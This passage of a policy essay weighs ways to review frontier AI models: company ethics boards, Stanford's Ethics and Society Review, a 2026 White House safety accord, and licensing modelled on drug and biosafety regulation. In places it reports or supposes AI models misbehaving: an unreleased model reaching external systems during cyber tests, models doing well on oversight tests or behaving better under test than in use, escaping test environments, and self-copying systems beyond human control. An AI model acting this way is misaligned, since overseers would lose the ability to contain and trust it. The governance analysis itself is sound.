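Blackman's proposal leaves each company to decide whether its board's decisions are final, as in medicine, or can be appealed. According to the summary, a board with more authority will probably reduce risk more. Researchers rejected by a medical board can come back with a better design, although the summary describes these boards as never reconsidering a rejected proposal. But managers can't overrule a medical board's refusal. This is the most important feature of medical boards, and a company would give it up if it let staff appeal to the chief executive.

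Medical boards also compare new cases with old ones, and Blackman would have companies do the same so that nobody can stretch a vague principle to fit the project at hand. A committee that turned down a contract with one country because of how its government operates would apply the same reasoning to the next country with a similar government. Where there was no precedent, members could work through invented cases. This is a good idea, but it restrains a company only if somebody records the decisions and can point to them later.

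Blackman returned to the subject in 2022, and an article from the American Association for Physician Leadership reports that its authors' experience confirms most of his main points. The article recommends four to seven members, not all of whom need to take part each time. At the London School of Economics, only the hardest projects go to the full board, much as the Common Rule lets one member approve low-risk studies.

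Committees like these already exist. Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort (2024), in *Investigating algorithm review boards for organizational responsible artificial intelligence governance*, interviewed 17 technical staff at various organizations. They confirmed that financial organizations had such boards and found that health organizations used them extensively, both alongside other safeguards. They concluded that research ethics boards alone were not enough to govern algorithms. The interviews make it hard to argue that company review is impractical. But a bank that rejects a lending model still has plenty of other business, while a frontier developer's income depends on the models under review.

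### Five design choices

How much a committee can do depends on how the company sets it up. Schuett and colleagues write for the developers of the most capable models and focus mainly on large-scale harm to people's lives and safety, including unlikely disasters. They divide the design of what they call an ethics board into five choices.

The company first has to decide what the board is for. It could advise the directors, oversee releases, help with risk assessments, check the company's risk management, interpret its ethical principles, or give whistleblowers somebody to go to. Overseeing releases is closest to what a research ethics board does. Schuett and colleagues make the same comparison, but their board would consider safety and ethics in general, not only the protection of research subjects. They also warn that if the board helps with risk assessments, other teams may become less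 careful because they expect it to catch their mistakes. This would be especially bad if the board only had time for a quick check.

A board's legal structure involves a trade-off between information and independence. Employees on an internal board know whom to ask and how the company works in practice, but management can disband the board, and members who oppose a profitable release may harm their careers. An external board is a separate legal entity under contract to the company, so its members are freer to disagree. It could also serve several companies and learn from all of them, but it would take longer to find out what is happening inside each one.

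Schuett and colleagues suggest that a special committee choose the first members and that the board then choose their successors, so that the company can't gradually fill the board with friends. The company should not be able to remove members because of what they decide. Most of the boards they looked at had 10 to 20 members, and no members of the external boards seemed to work full time. The ethics board at Axon, which makes Tasers, had two official meetings a year. That may be enough for general advice, but hardly enough to review each new model.

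Voting rules that require a large majority or high attendance may often keep a board from acting. Such a deadlock stops the trial at a research ethics board, but it allows the release at a company that releases models unless its board objects.

The board's decisions can also be binding or advisory. Schuett and colleagues think it very difficult, perhaps impossible, to make an internal board's decisions legally binding. An external board can have a contract that requires the company to follow its decisions, possibly with penalties. The board still can't physically stop the company, which could break the contract and pay any penalty. Without such a contract, members can still publish their views or resign in protest, and employees can threaten to leave.

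Finally, the board needs money, information and sometimes outside experts. Meta funds its Oversight Board several years in advance through a trust, which makes it harder to punish the board by cutting its budget. Securing good information is more difficult than securing money, because a company can leave out a bad result or bury it in a long document. Schuett and colleagues therefore advise boards to combine several sources, including trusted employees and the company's internal auditors.

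A company that wanted something close to a research ethics board would therefore set up a separate body to approve releases, agree by contract to obey it, let its members choose their successors, and fund it years ahead. Schuett and colleagues expect few companies to do this because it would take power away from them. At the time of writing, the only ethics board they knew of that could make binding decisions was Meta's Oversight Board, and its decisions were about social media posts.

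Schuett and colleagues don't think even a well-designed ethics board would be enough. They call it an additional "layer of defense", because directors, risk teams and internal auditors already do most of what it would do. This duplication is inefficient, but worthwhile when a mistake could be catastrophic, since one group may notice what another has missed. Much also depends on whether the members are willing and able to do the job, which no charter can guarantee. Their paper therefore supports a more modest view than Blackman's article does, that a developer should probably have a good committee but shouldn't rely on it alone.

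### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

Perhaps the best-studied committee of this kind is Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review, which examines proposals for grants from the university's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence. No law requires the review, but the institute releases no money until the review is complete. Bernstein and colleagues, who designed and ran it, reported on its first year.

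Researchers submit a statement, usually about a page long, with their grant application. They describe the project's risks to society, to particular groups and to the wider world, and explain what they will do about them. At first many researchers simply argued that the risks were unlikely, so the organizers began to require specific remedies.

The institute picks the proposals it would like to fund on their merits and sends them to the panel, whose members come from departments such as computer science, medicine, philosophy and anthropology. At least two members read each proposal and score their concern from 1 to 5. The panel meets to discuss the most worrying ones, then either recommends funding or asks the researchers to respond, and the exchange can take several rounds.

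The panel reviewed 41 proposals that year, six for large grants and 35 for small "seed" grants. It sent back all six of the large ones and ten of the small ones, or 39% of the total. Three of the small proposals went through more than one round. The panel eventually supported all 41, although at least one member had wanted to veto several.

One of the large proposals was for AI tutors. The panel worried that schools might use them to replace teachers and that the data might not represent all students. It also worried that a system rewarded for keeping students enrolled might focus on those likely to stay anyway and neglect those most likely to quit, who are often poor. The researchers agreed to design the tutors for use with a teacher in the room, to test them with diverse groups, and to consult experts on educational equity throughout the project.

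The panel got a weaker commitment from a team that wanted to detect stress at work. Employers or repressive governments could use such a system for surveillance, but the team first explained how it would protect its own data, without addressing what others might do later. The team eventually promised to explain the system's privacy features, and why they mattered, in every paper it published. The panel accepted this, although a future manufacturer could ignore those papers.

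The researchers mostly liked the review process. Of the 26 who answered a survey about the seed grants, 15 (58%) said the review had influenced the design of their project, including four of the six whose proposals the panel had sent back. All 26 were willing to go through the review again, though about eight would only if they had to. Twenty agreed at least somewhat that the panel should have the power to reject proposals.

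Of 16 researchers interviewed, four could name a concrete change they had made because of the review, and one of their teams was thinking of rebuilding its whole project around privacy. Six more were at an early stage and expected the review to shape their work. Five saw no effect on their design. The last said the panel's comments concerned data the team had already collected, which is a small example of why review should come before the research starts.

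On 26 of the 35 seed proposals, panel members also raised an ethical issue that the applicants had not mentioned, most often harm to a particular group of people. This finding is useful and doesn't depend on the researchers' opinions. Outsiders seem to notice problems that a project's own staff miss, even when the staff have just spent hours looking for them.

The survey results are weaker evidence. About a third of the projects did not respond, and nobody had measured the researchers' attitudes beforehand. A few researchers had applied for the grant partly because they liked the idea of the review. One engineer felt the final round of questions was busywork that was never going to change the research. Most importantly, the study recorded whether researchers changed their plans, not whether the changes prevented harm.

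The panel's power also came from the institute, which could withhold the money and kept the final decision. A researcher who disliked the panel's demands could look for another funder. Bernstein and colleagues cite this as a reason the review does not threaten academic freedom, but it also means that a determined researcher could avoid the review.

They suggest that companies could get similar leverage from how they allocate resources such as staff positions. At a frontier developer, computing time might work even better, because nobody can train a large model without it. But the executives who control computing time usually want the model, whereas Stanford's institute had much less to lose if one of 41 projects was late.

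### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which they promised to build up their own review. Microsoft did not sign. In the accord's title, "super intelligence" means AI in general, not only AI far beyond human ability. It is President Donald Trump's preferred name for AI, as Hiscott and Hendrycks explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (2026).

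The accord has four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out:

1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. This covers cyber, biological and chemical risks, and the company should make sure that models do not hack into other systems.

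2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes this team as "empowered", though not what it has the power to do.

3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.

4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

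The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards.

On paper, this is better than what some of the companies had. Meta's first safety framework gave no outsider a vote on releases, so independent directors who hear from an outside auditor could be a real improvement there. The monitoring also starts during training, before the company has announced a release date. The third layer has already had some effect, since OpenAI presents its embedded assessments as part of keeping its promise.

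But the accord is about finding and fixing problems, and none of its four layers, as Mascellino and Open Magazine report them, includes a power to stop a release. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee already goes further, because it can delay one. The accord also has no stated penalty for a company that ignores it, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). The signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but set no date for doing so.

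Trump argued that the companies could be trusted to govern themselves. He called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", as Basu reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026). He also compared the accord to a constitution. He treated the signatures themselves as a safeguard, saying that "the biggest people in the world" had signed, that he had signed as president, and that this made the accord "a form of protection", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). His adviser David Sacks said that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave a commercial reason to believe them, saying that companies earn trust through safety.

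This view is partly right, because a chief executive who has made a public promise alongside the president and five other companies will find it embarrassing to break, and a rival may point out the breach. But embarrassment deters a company only if outsiders learn about it, and the accord's reports go to the company's own directors. The comparison with a constitution is also poor, because constitutions generally set out who can overrule whom.

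Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the accord but called it only "a start". Trump said he was considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI, which would seem unnecessary if the companies could police themselves.

### Who appoints the reviewers

The obvious objection to company committees is that the developer picks the members, but supporters can reply that a hospital can also appoint its own research ethics board. Under the Common Rule, four of that board's five members may be hospital employees, and Blackman's proposal has the same minimum of one outsider. If a board like that can decide whether 200 patients receive an untested heart drug, it seems inconsistent to dismiss a company's committee just because the company appointed it.

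The reply is partly fair, but federal rules stop a hospital from overruling its reviewers or rewriting their criteria. A developer's reviewers usually lack these protections. The reviewers' personal stakes also often differ. A nurse on a hospital board will probably be paid the same whether or not the heart trial goes ahead, while an employee of an AI developer may own shares that are worth more if the model is released on time.

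A developer could provide some of these protections voluntarily. It could sign the kind of contract that Schuett and colleagues describe and give an independent body the final say over its releases, as Meta did for disputed posts. No frontier developer has yet done so for its models.

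## The view that only review required by law will do, and what its rules would contain

No frontier developer has given an independent body the final say over its models. Some people think this is because a company will not keep up a review that costs it a lot of money, so they believe the law has to require one.

Supporters of legally required review first argue that a developer collects the revenue from a new model, while other people would bear much of the harm from a bad one. If criminals use a model to shut down a hospital's computers, the hospital and its patients suffer most. The developer's reputation may suffer, and it may lose a lawsuit if somebody can prove that the attack depended on the model. The developer therefore has a reason to accept risks that the hospital would not. Medical research has a similar imbalance, since a researcher can build a career on a trial whose risks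 fall on the patients.

Fines after the event may not correct this. According to AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), rich technology companies often treat fines as a line in the annual budget. A drug company, by contrast, cannot sell a new drug until the regulator approves it, which gives the company a much stronger reason to obey.

A company can also weaken or abolish a committee it set up itself. Anthropic dropped its promise to hold back unilaterally when its safeguards fell short, and OpenAI's 2026 framework does not mention the Deployment Safety Board that OpenAI once shared with Microsoft. Both companies may have had good reasons, but neither needed a regulator's permission. A company is most likely to want such a change when a committee is about to block something valuable, which is when outsiders most need the committee.

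Competition adds to the pressure. Two developers might both prefer to spend three more months on testing, but both may release early because each expects to lose customers if the other releases first. OpenAI has described its own position in much this way. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, the company called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), it argued that a lab that holds back alone can lose ground to its rivals. It wants developers to adopt shared rules that would require each of them to show that its safeguards were adequate before it passed an agreed threshold.

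In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real" but believes that competition over responsible practices, a "Race to the Top", can counteract it (Amodei, 2026). He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. After a few such messages, he says, the other companies become much more interested in the practice. This probably works for practices that recruits can see and that don't cost much. Pressure from recruits is a weaker reason for a company to keep a finished model off the market while customers go elsewhere. Amodei also proposes legislation that would include risk assessments, audits and limits on the pace of development.

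OpenAI is also asking for a law. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, concedes on the company's behalf that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules" and calls for mandatory national requirements. Lehane's list consists mainly of testing, independent assessment, security and incident reports, and does not include a licence that a government could refuse. Markus Anderljung and colleagues, quoted by AI Now Institute, went further and suggested that developers should need a government licence to deploy a frontier model widely, and potentially to develop one, as companies already do in banking, air travel and power generation. Only a requirement of this kind would give reviewers the power over a model that a research ethics board has over a trial.

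### Ethics washing

Some critics also suspect company committees of ethics washing, which means using ethics bodies or principles to look responsible and ward off regulation without changing conduct. *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (2021) reports that many critics see ethics washing as a way for technology companies to protect their autonomy and profits. Ben Wagner, who studies technology policy, argued in 2018 that companies could use ethics to escape regulation, because they can pick whichever principles suit them. He set conditions for taking such commitments seriously, including independent outside oversight, transparent decisions and a stable list of standards. Most review committees at frontier developers would fail at least one of these conditions.

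The philosopher Thomas Metzinger described ethics washing in the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, of which he was a member. The group had many members from industry and very few ethicists. He had worked on a list of "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, such as weapons that select and kill people on their own. In 2019 he wrote that the group had removed the phrase "red lines" from its guidelines and softened the list. A public body had appointed this group, so moving an ethics committee out of a company may not help much if industry still holds many of the seats and the committee can only give advice.

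Rodrigo Ochigame, then a graduate student at MIT, argued more broadly in a December 2019 article that technology companies had promoted the whole field of "ethical AI" to avoid legal restrictions. The article caused a heated debate. Motives are hard to prove and often mixed. An executive may approve a committee in the hope of avoiding a law, while its members want to prevent harm and sometimes succeed.

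Bietti (2022), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, warns against the opposite mistake of treating ethics and moral philosophy as trivial because companies have misused them. Bietti argues that moral philosophy does not favour self-regulation and can help people compare different kinds of regulation. Lawmakers who require developers to show acceptable safety would need that help, because they have to decide how much risk is acceptable, whose losses count, and how to weigh a likely benefit against an unlikely disaster. These remain ethical questions even after lawmakers write the answers into a statute. So although the ethics-washing critique is a good argument against committees without power, it gives little reason to reject ethical review.

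### Models for a binding rule

Lawmakers could model a binding rule on the committees that have overseen genetic engineering since the 1970s, which match the amount of review to the risk. In 1974 a group of leading biologists asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different sources, because nobody knew how dangerous the results might be. After scientists discussed the risks at Asilomar, California, in 1975, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines under which institutional biosafety committees review experiments. *Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee* (Jordan, 2019) reports that the NIH had 1,362 such committees on its register by September 2019.

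These guidelines have an unusually wide reach within an institution. If a university receives NIH money for recombinant DNA research, all its research in the field must comply, including projects NIH does not fund, according to an NIH brochure. But the guidelines do not bind a company that takes no such money. An AI rule with the same limit would miss most frontier development, so an effective rule would have to apply no matter who pays for the work.

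Drug approval already applies to privately funded products. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, describe it as compulsory testing combined with a veto. The regulator requires a company to run tests, then uses the results to decide whether the company may go ahead. The regulator usually sets a higher standard than the company would, so the company tests more. The newest drugs also tend to earn the most, so even a very profitable company wants to stay on good terms with the agency that will judge its next drug.

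Jordan's paper adapts the biosafety system to AI. Each institution would have a local AI review committee, and the riskiest projects would also go to a federal committee. The committees would answer narrow questions about the harm a project might do, and would not review its methods or the overall value of AI research. The table compares some of Jordan's levels of review with those for genetic engineering.

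| What researchers must do first | Genetic engineering | AI, in Jordan's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Go through both local and national review | Make a microbe resistant to a drug, if this could make a disease harder to control | Deploy a system without reliable ways to correct it or shut it down |
| Get the local committee's approval | Test engineered microbes on whole animals, at the second containment level or above | Test a new learning algorithm without contact with people or animals |
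| Notify the local committee | Create engineered rodents that need only the lowest containment level | Take apart an existing system in a class or laboratory to see how it works |
| Nothing | Buy engineered rodents | Buy a commercial system to study it |

The levels are sensible, but the risk groups they're based on look dated. Jordan sorts AI systems into four groups, mainly by how much they could interfere with people's decisions and welfare and whether anyone could correct the damage. Autocorrect software that makes people worse at spelling is in group 2. Group 4 is for superintelligent systems that copy themselves beyond human control. It's hard to say where a model like Astra, which can find unknown security flaws, would belong. Jordan would probably send it to the federal committee as dual-use research, meaning research that people could use to cause harm.

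### When review would start

A drug regulator mainly decides whether a company may sell a drug. Carpenter and Ezell point out that a drug that fails its trials can sit on a shelf with little danger that someone will seize and use it, whereas a thief could copy a trained model. A model can also do harm before release. In August 2026 eWeek reported that an unreleased OpenAI model had accessed external systems during the company's own cyber tests, and a rule that applied only to releases would have come too late to prevent this.

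A binding rule would need checks before a developer starts or continues a large training run, before its staff use the model widely, and before release. The check before training could be fairly light, because nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. It would mostly cover security, monitoring and the conditions under which training must stop.

Defining which models the rule covers is harder. Some biosafety thresholds are clear. Middle Tennessee State University's summary of the guidelines (MTSU, 2026) lists one for experiments with toxin genes, which applies if less than 100 nanograms of the toxin per kilogram of body weight is enough to kill half of the animals that receive it. Researchers can usually look up this dose before starting, but developers can't do the same for the abilities of a model that does not exist yet.

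A developer can estimate how much computing power a training run will take, but a threshold based on computing power goes out of date as developers learn to train equally capable models with less of it. Carpenter and Ezell note that experts have criticised existing legal definitions of risky models for covering both too much and too little. The rule might work best if it used computing power to decide who must register a training run, and tests of the model's abilities to decide how much review follows.

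### What the developer would file

The application for a new drug includes animal tests, small trials that look mainly for toxicity in healthy people, and larger trials in patients. The company has to register the drug before testing it on people, and the regulator can follow the trials more or less as they happen, so a company that ran ten trials would find it hard to submit only the best two. AI developers should likewise have to register their important safety tests in advance and report all the results.

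The main document for a model would probably be a safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, tie each safety case to the setting in which people will use the system, because a good argument that a model is safe as a homework chatbot would not cover the same model running a power company's computers. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommended that governments consider using safety cases to check whether developers comply with future regulation.

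In September 2026, OpenAI wrote that such documentation "should be required" before frontier training runs continue, and published guidelines for what the document might contain. According to 卜's Chinese news report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* ("OpenAI issues AI training safety guidelines"), the document should explain how the company discourages bad behaviour during training, contains the model and monitors what it does. A different staff member then looks for weaknesses in the argument and writes a dissent report, to which the training team has to reply. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Training stops automatically if nobody responds to a priority alarm in time.

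This process is stricter than the Safety Advisory Group's, since the chief executive can reject that group's recommendations. The dissent report is an especially good idea, and a law could require it with little added burden. But everyone who holds a veto is a senior leader of the company, and the company can change its guidelines. OpenAI also acknowledges that these cases are difficult to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings new complexity.

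Jordan's filing form covers practical matters that a safety case might leave out. Researchers would state their expertise and conflicts of interest, how long the project will last, where it will run, whether the system can reach a network, and how they will protect it from hackers. Jordan would also list projects in a public database, modelled on the registries for clinical trials. Developers would object that this exposes trade secrets. Drug companies had the same worry, and Jordan thinks the way trial registries handled it is a useful precedent.

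A duty to file evidence could also produce new knowledge. Amy Kapczynski, an adviser to the AI Now Institute's project, has written that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out.

### An invented example of the burden of proof

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer wants to release a model that would benefit society by 20 units. The model might also cause a disaster that would do 1,000 units of harm. The best estimate of the probability of disaster is 1%, but there is little evidence, and it could credibly be as high as 5%.

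At the best estimate, the expected harm is 1% of 1,000, or 10 units. This is less than the benefit of 20 units, so the model should be released. At the upper bound, the expected harm is 5% of 1,000, or 50 units, which is more than the benefit, so the model should not be released. The break-even probability is 2%, because 2% of 1,000 is 20.

Even if the regulator and the developer agree on every number, the decision now depends on who has the burden of proof. If the regulator must prove that the model is too dangerous, it has to show that the probability is above 2%. It can't do that when the best estimate is 1%, so the developer can release the model. If the developer must prove that the model is acceptably safe, it has to show that the probability is below 2%. It can't do that while 5% remains credible, so it has to wait.

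The developer might then run more tests that lower the upper bound to 1.5%. Expected harm at the bound falls to 15 units, and the developer is allowed to release the model. The best estimate need not have changed, because the developer had to reduce the uncertainty around it. If the burden had been on the regulator, the developer could have released the model without those tests, and would have had little reason to pay for tests that might produce unfavorable results.

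For some risks it is easy to work out how much testing this would take. If a system completes a series of independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is roughly three divided by the number of trials. The bound is about 5% after 60 trials and about 1.5% after 200. But the worst AI risks can't be broken into independent trials, and a model may behave better in a test than in use.

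The same example shows why the developer shouldn't make the decision. Suppose it received the whole benefit of 20 but had to pay for only 100 of the 1,000 units of harm. It would then expect to gain from release at any probability of harm below 20%, ten times society's break-even point of 2%.

An economist could object that decisions should follow the best estimate. If the probability really is 1%, a refusal leaves society 10 units worse off on average, and a regulator that always used the upper bound would block many useful models. This is a good reason not to use upper bounds for minor or reversible harms. For a disaster, the developer's incentives matter more, because the developer usually supplies the estimate and gains from a low one, but needs evidence to lower the upper bound. The bound must still be credible. Carpenter and Ezell warn that a regulator should not choose the strictest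 response just because somebody can imagine the end of the world.

For some risks, it may be impossible to calculate a credible bound. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the science of loss-of-control risk is at an early stage. Researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and developers may simply have trained their models to do well on the existing tests, so it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even for the next few months. If Cotra is right, testing may never get the bound below 2%, and a strict burden of proof would in effect ban the model. Some supporters of precaution would welcome that. Lawmakers who would not should set a weaker standard for now and say openly that they are doing so.

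Developers need to know the standard in advance. In July 2026 the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complained that developers had held back models after a White House evaluation process, and that nobody knew what had made the models too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough. Cato thinks such vetting is a mistake in general, but its complaint is a good argument for a written test.

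### Who would review, and who would pay

A biosafety committee must have at least five members with the right expertise between them, according to a self-assessment guide from NIH (2014). At least two must come from outside the institution, twice the Common Rule's minimum. Jordan's AI committee would have at least seven human members, including AI experts, but only one would have to be an outsider. That seems too few when a single decision could cost the company billions of dollars. Jordan also wants a member to speak "for" AI systems as they become more capable, much as veterinarians look after the interests of animals on animal research committees.

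For frontier models, it would be safer if a public agency appointed all reviewers and barred them from owning shares in AI developers. A company's own committee could still handle minor changes and prepare the filing, since its members have the best access to staff and test results.

Jordan suggests paying for review out of research overheads or with a fee for each project. Fees are a problem mainly when the developer can choose who receives them. Drug companies pay substantial fees to the FDA, but they can't take their application to a friendlier American agency. AI developers could pay a levy into a common fund, which the agency could use to hire reviewers and assign them to models. Reviewers would then not have to negotiate their next job with the company they were judging. Transluce is currently negotiating with OpenAI in this way. But the levy would not solve the shortage of experts,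 because many of the people who understand frontier models best work for the developers or would like to.

### Refusal, deadlines and appeals

The rules would have to let reviewers refuse a training run or release, and bar the developer's executives from overruling them. Carpenter and Ezell distinguish rules that require approval from weaker ones that only require a company to run tests or disclose results. Under the weaker rules, a company may be able to report a worrying result and carry on.

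The reviewers should also be able to suspend an approved model if it causes serious harm, just as a drug regulator can take a drug off the market. But suspension works only while the developer controls the model. Once thousands of people have downloaded a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, nobody can get them all back. If a developer plans to publish the weights, the reviewers have to make the right decision before release.

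Critics worry most about delay. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that AI can help doctors read scans, speed up drug discovery and find weaknesses in computer systems, so delaying a model could slow progress across the whole economy. The invented example partly supports this concern. If the extra tests took so long that more than a quarter of the benefit was lost, the expected harm of 15 units at the upper bound would again exceed the remaining benefit.

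A binding rule should therefore give reviewers a deadline, perhaps a few weeks for an update and a few months for a new model. It also has to specify what happens if they miss it. Automatic approval would let models through an understaffed agency without anyone examining them, while automatic refusal would let the agency avoid awkward decisions by doing nothing. One compromise is to keep the model on hold but let the developer ask a court to order a decision by a certain date.

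According to the same critique, approval favours big companies, which can pay for lawyers and withstand long waits, over startups and university laboratories. Lehane would apply the federal requirements only to the few well-resourced laboratories that develop the most capable systems. This answers the objection unless small developers become able to build equally dangerous models.

A developer should also be able to appeal. Jordan warns that committees without a proper appeal process frustrate researchers and lead some to break the rules deliberately. The appeal could go to a second panel of experts, and a court could check that both panels followed the law. The refusal should stand during the appeal, or developers would appeal every time just to release the model sooner.

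### After approval

Review must continue after approval, because both the model and its uses will change. Researchers must get a biosafety committee's approval before they begin any modified research, and must report accidents such as needle pricks, spills and escaped animals, according to the University of Oregon's *Guide to the NIH Guidelines* (2026). Rules for AI could require developers to report comparable events promptly, such as a model getting out of its test environment or somebody switching off a monitoring system.

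Changes are harder to regulate in models than in drugs. A drug is the same molecule in every pharmacy, so regulators can pool evidence from thousands of patients. A developer or customer can retrain a model on new data or connect it to tools that give it new abilities, and evidence about the original model may then no longer apply. Reviewers could not examine every small change, so the rule would have to list the major ones that need fresh approval, such as a new round of reinforcement learning or access to a new kind of tool.

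Customers may also make decisions that affect safety, such as whether to add their own monitoring. Carpenter and Ezell think regulators might want to approve some of these decisions too, but note that customers often lack the expertise and information to test a model properly. The developer would probably have to set conditions of use and check that its larger customers follow them.

Drug regulators often ask for further studies after approval, and companies are slow to finish them. Carpenter and Ezell cite a review of the drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 study commitments, or 31%, and had submitted another eight for FDA review. A company has less reason to hurry once its product is on sale. For AI, it would be better to give approvals an expiry date, so that a developer who failed to deliver the promised evidence would lose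 permission to offer the model.

### Penalties and inspection

If developers treat fines as a routine expense, the penalty for breaking the rule has to threaten something they value more. As with drugs, an AI regulator could refuse to consider a developer's next model for approval until the company had dealt with a serious violation. This might hurt a frontier developer more than almost any fine, because customers quickly move on to newer models.

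Jordan also wants each institution to name an official who accepts responsibility for its review committee. The official might face a fine or jail for approving dangerous research or failing to send it to a higher level. The threat would make the official more careful, but it could also make them refuse anything doubtful. Prison should therefore probably be reserved for people who hide evidence, not those who make an honest mistake.

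The reviewers need supervision as well. Jordan lists several ways review committees have gone wrong: rigid procedures, members chosen for their views, capture by powerful interests, and too little money or authority. The biosafety system only partly deals with these problems. Committees must register with the NIH, but the agency's 2014 self-assessment guide produces no score and leaves institutions to judge their own programmes. Animal research committees often have outside accreditation, though Jordan notes that people have questioned whether it improves care.

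An AI regulator should probably be more open than this. It could publish each decision with the votes and reasons, leaving out trade secrets and anything that would help an attacker. The NIH's national committee on recombinant DNA held public hearings on difficult projects, and the government published its decisions. Each year, a separate inspector could also give new experts the files from a sample of past approvals and see whether they reach the same conclusions.

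### Whether a government could enforce the rule

Carpenter and Ezell, writing in 2024, doubted that governments were ready for such a system. Drug approval works partly because regulators know which companies make drugs, what the product is, what usually goes wrong, and when a company is running a trial. For example, researchers have studied liver damage from drugs for decades, and can measure it and estimate how often it will happen. Regulators knew much less about the risks of AI. Tests in which experts try to make a model misbehave can find only the problems that somebody thinks to look for. Banks went through similar stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis, but these did not include a large enough fall in house prices.

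Enforcement also takes a lot of people. Carpenter and Ezell report that American government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in May 2022, and nobody watched AI developers nearly as closely. A large training run needs a great deal of computing power in big data centres, which helps regulators because the companies that own these centres could report it. But a developer could move to a country with looser rules, and a dangerous model could spread from there.

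None of this makes approval impossible. *Certified Safe* (2024) argues for this kind of approval for frontier models, but lists several measures that governments should take first. Drug regulation also developed in stages. The US government could take bad drugs off the market from 1906, but it began reviewing new drugs before sale only in the 1930s, and Congress did not require proof that they worked until 1962. European countries long had looser drug rules, and later moved towards the stricter American ones instead of competing to be lax.

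A government could start the same way with AI, by making developers register large training runs and report incidents, then add a veto once the tests were good enough. Carpenter and Ezell see some promise in this gradual approach, but also a serious danger. Drug laws became stricter partly in response to crises, and the country recovered from each of them. The worst AI disasters might leave no one able to improve the rules afterwards.

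## The view that research ethics boards are the wrong model for AI

Licensing rules for AI would borrow two features from medicine, review before an activity begins and reviewers who can refuse it. Some critics say medicine is the wrong model because research ethics boards exist to protect the people in a study, while AI mostly threatens people who are not in one. Other critics object to precaution itself, whether or not it is modeled on medicine. Someone who supports precaution may still want a body very different from a research ethics board.

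### Harm to people outside the study

A board that reviews a heart trial knows whom it is protecting, for example 200 patients who have each signed a consent form. A board that reviews a general-purpose model has no such list, because the model may harm people who have never used it. The trial also ends, whereas the model's developer may retrain it or connect it to new tools several times a year.

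*Beyond Research Ethics*, which is about research that combines neuroscience with computing, adds that a single application at the start can turn ethics into a matter of ticking boxes, and that a focus on individual participants can hide larger problems. Board members also have to judge a new technology while its effects may still be unknown.

Some harmful systems never reach a board because nobody calls them research. Brian Jackson, a pathologist at the University of Utah, gives the example of a widely used program for finding patients with complex health needs in Relias Media's *IRBs Are Reviewing Artificial Intelligence Research, Outside Expertise Needed*. The program underestimated the future needs of Black patients. Hospitals used it for case management rather than research, so no research ethics board oversaw it.

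### The rule on long-range effects

Even when a board reviews a project, the Common Rule limits which harms it should consider. Under section 46.111(a)(2) of the HHS text, a board that is judging a study's risks "should not consider possible long-range effects" of putting its findings to use. The rule gives effects on public policy as an example.

This limit goes back to the national commission that Congress created in 1974. In its report on review boards, printed in the Federal Register (1978), the commission did not want the board to count long-range effects as research risks. It thought a university might reasonably consider those effects when deciding whether to host a study, and that the board could advise the university on them. The current rule has dropped the sentence about advice, though university officials can still turn down a study that the board has approved.

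The main purpose of the rule is to limit boards to harms they can reasonably foresee. In *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022), the health department's advisory committee on human research protections (SACHRP) describes long-range effects as speculative and often dependent on a chain of other events. One of its examples is a study of aggression in the younger brothers of teenage offenders. A board should consider that the study could directly stigmatize these families, but not that it could lead politicians to put such families under surveillance, because that would depend on many later decisions. The rule probably also protects researchers from board members who dislike the policies that a study might support.

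SACHRP recommends that boards try to reduce any risk to people outside the study that is more than minimal and follows closely from the research. One such risk is that a trial participant could infect a family member.

This criterion would cover some serious harms from AI. If a model broke into another company's computers during a test, the harm would come directly from the test. But if criminals used the finished model to attack a hospital, the harm would depend on what the criminals chose to do, and a board would probably treat it as too remote, even if it was likely. SACHRP itself notes that an event can be highly probable but causally remote. The critics' case is strongest here, because much of the worry about frontier models concerns what other people will do with them.

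People disagree about how strict the rule against considering downstream consequences is. The political scientist Margaret Levi, who helped design Stanford's separate review of social harms, told Relias Media that boards are "legally prohibited" from considering them. *Dealing With the Long-Term Social Implications of Research* (2011) describes the regulations as strongly discouraging it and reports that boards often do it anyway.

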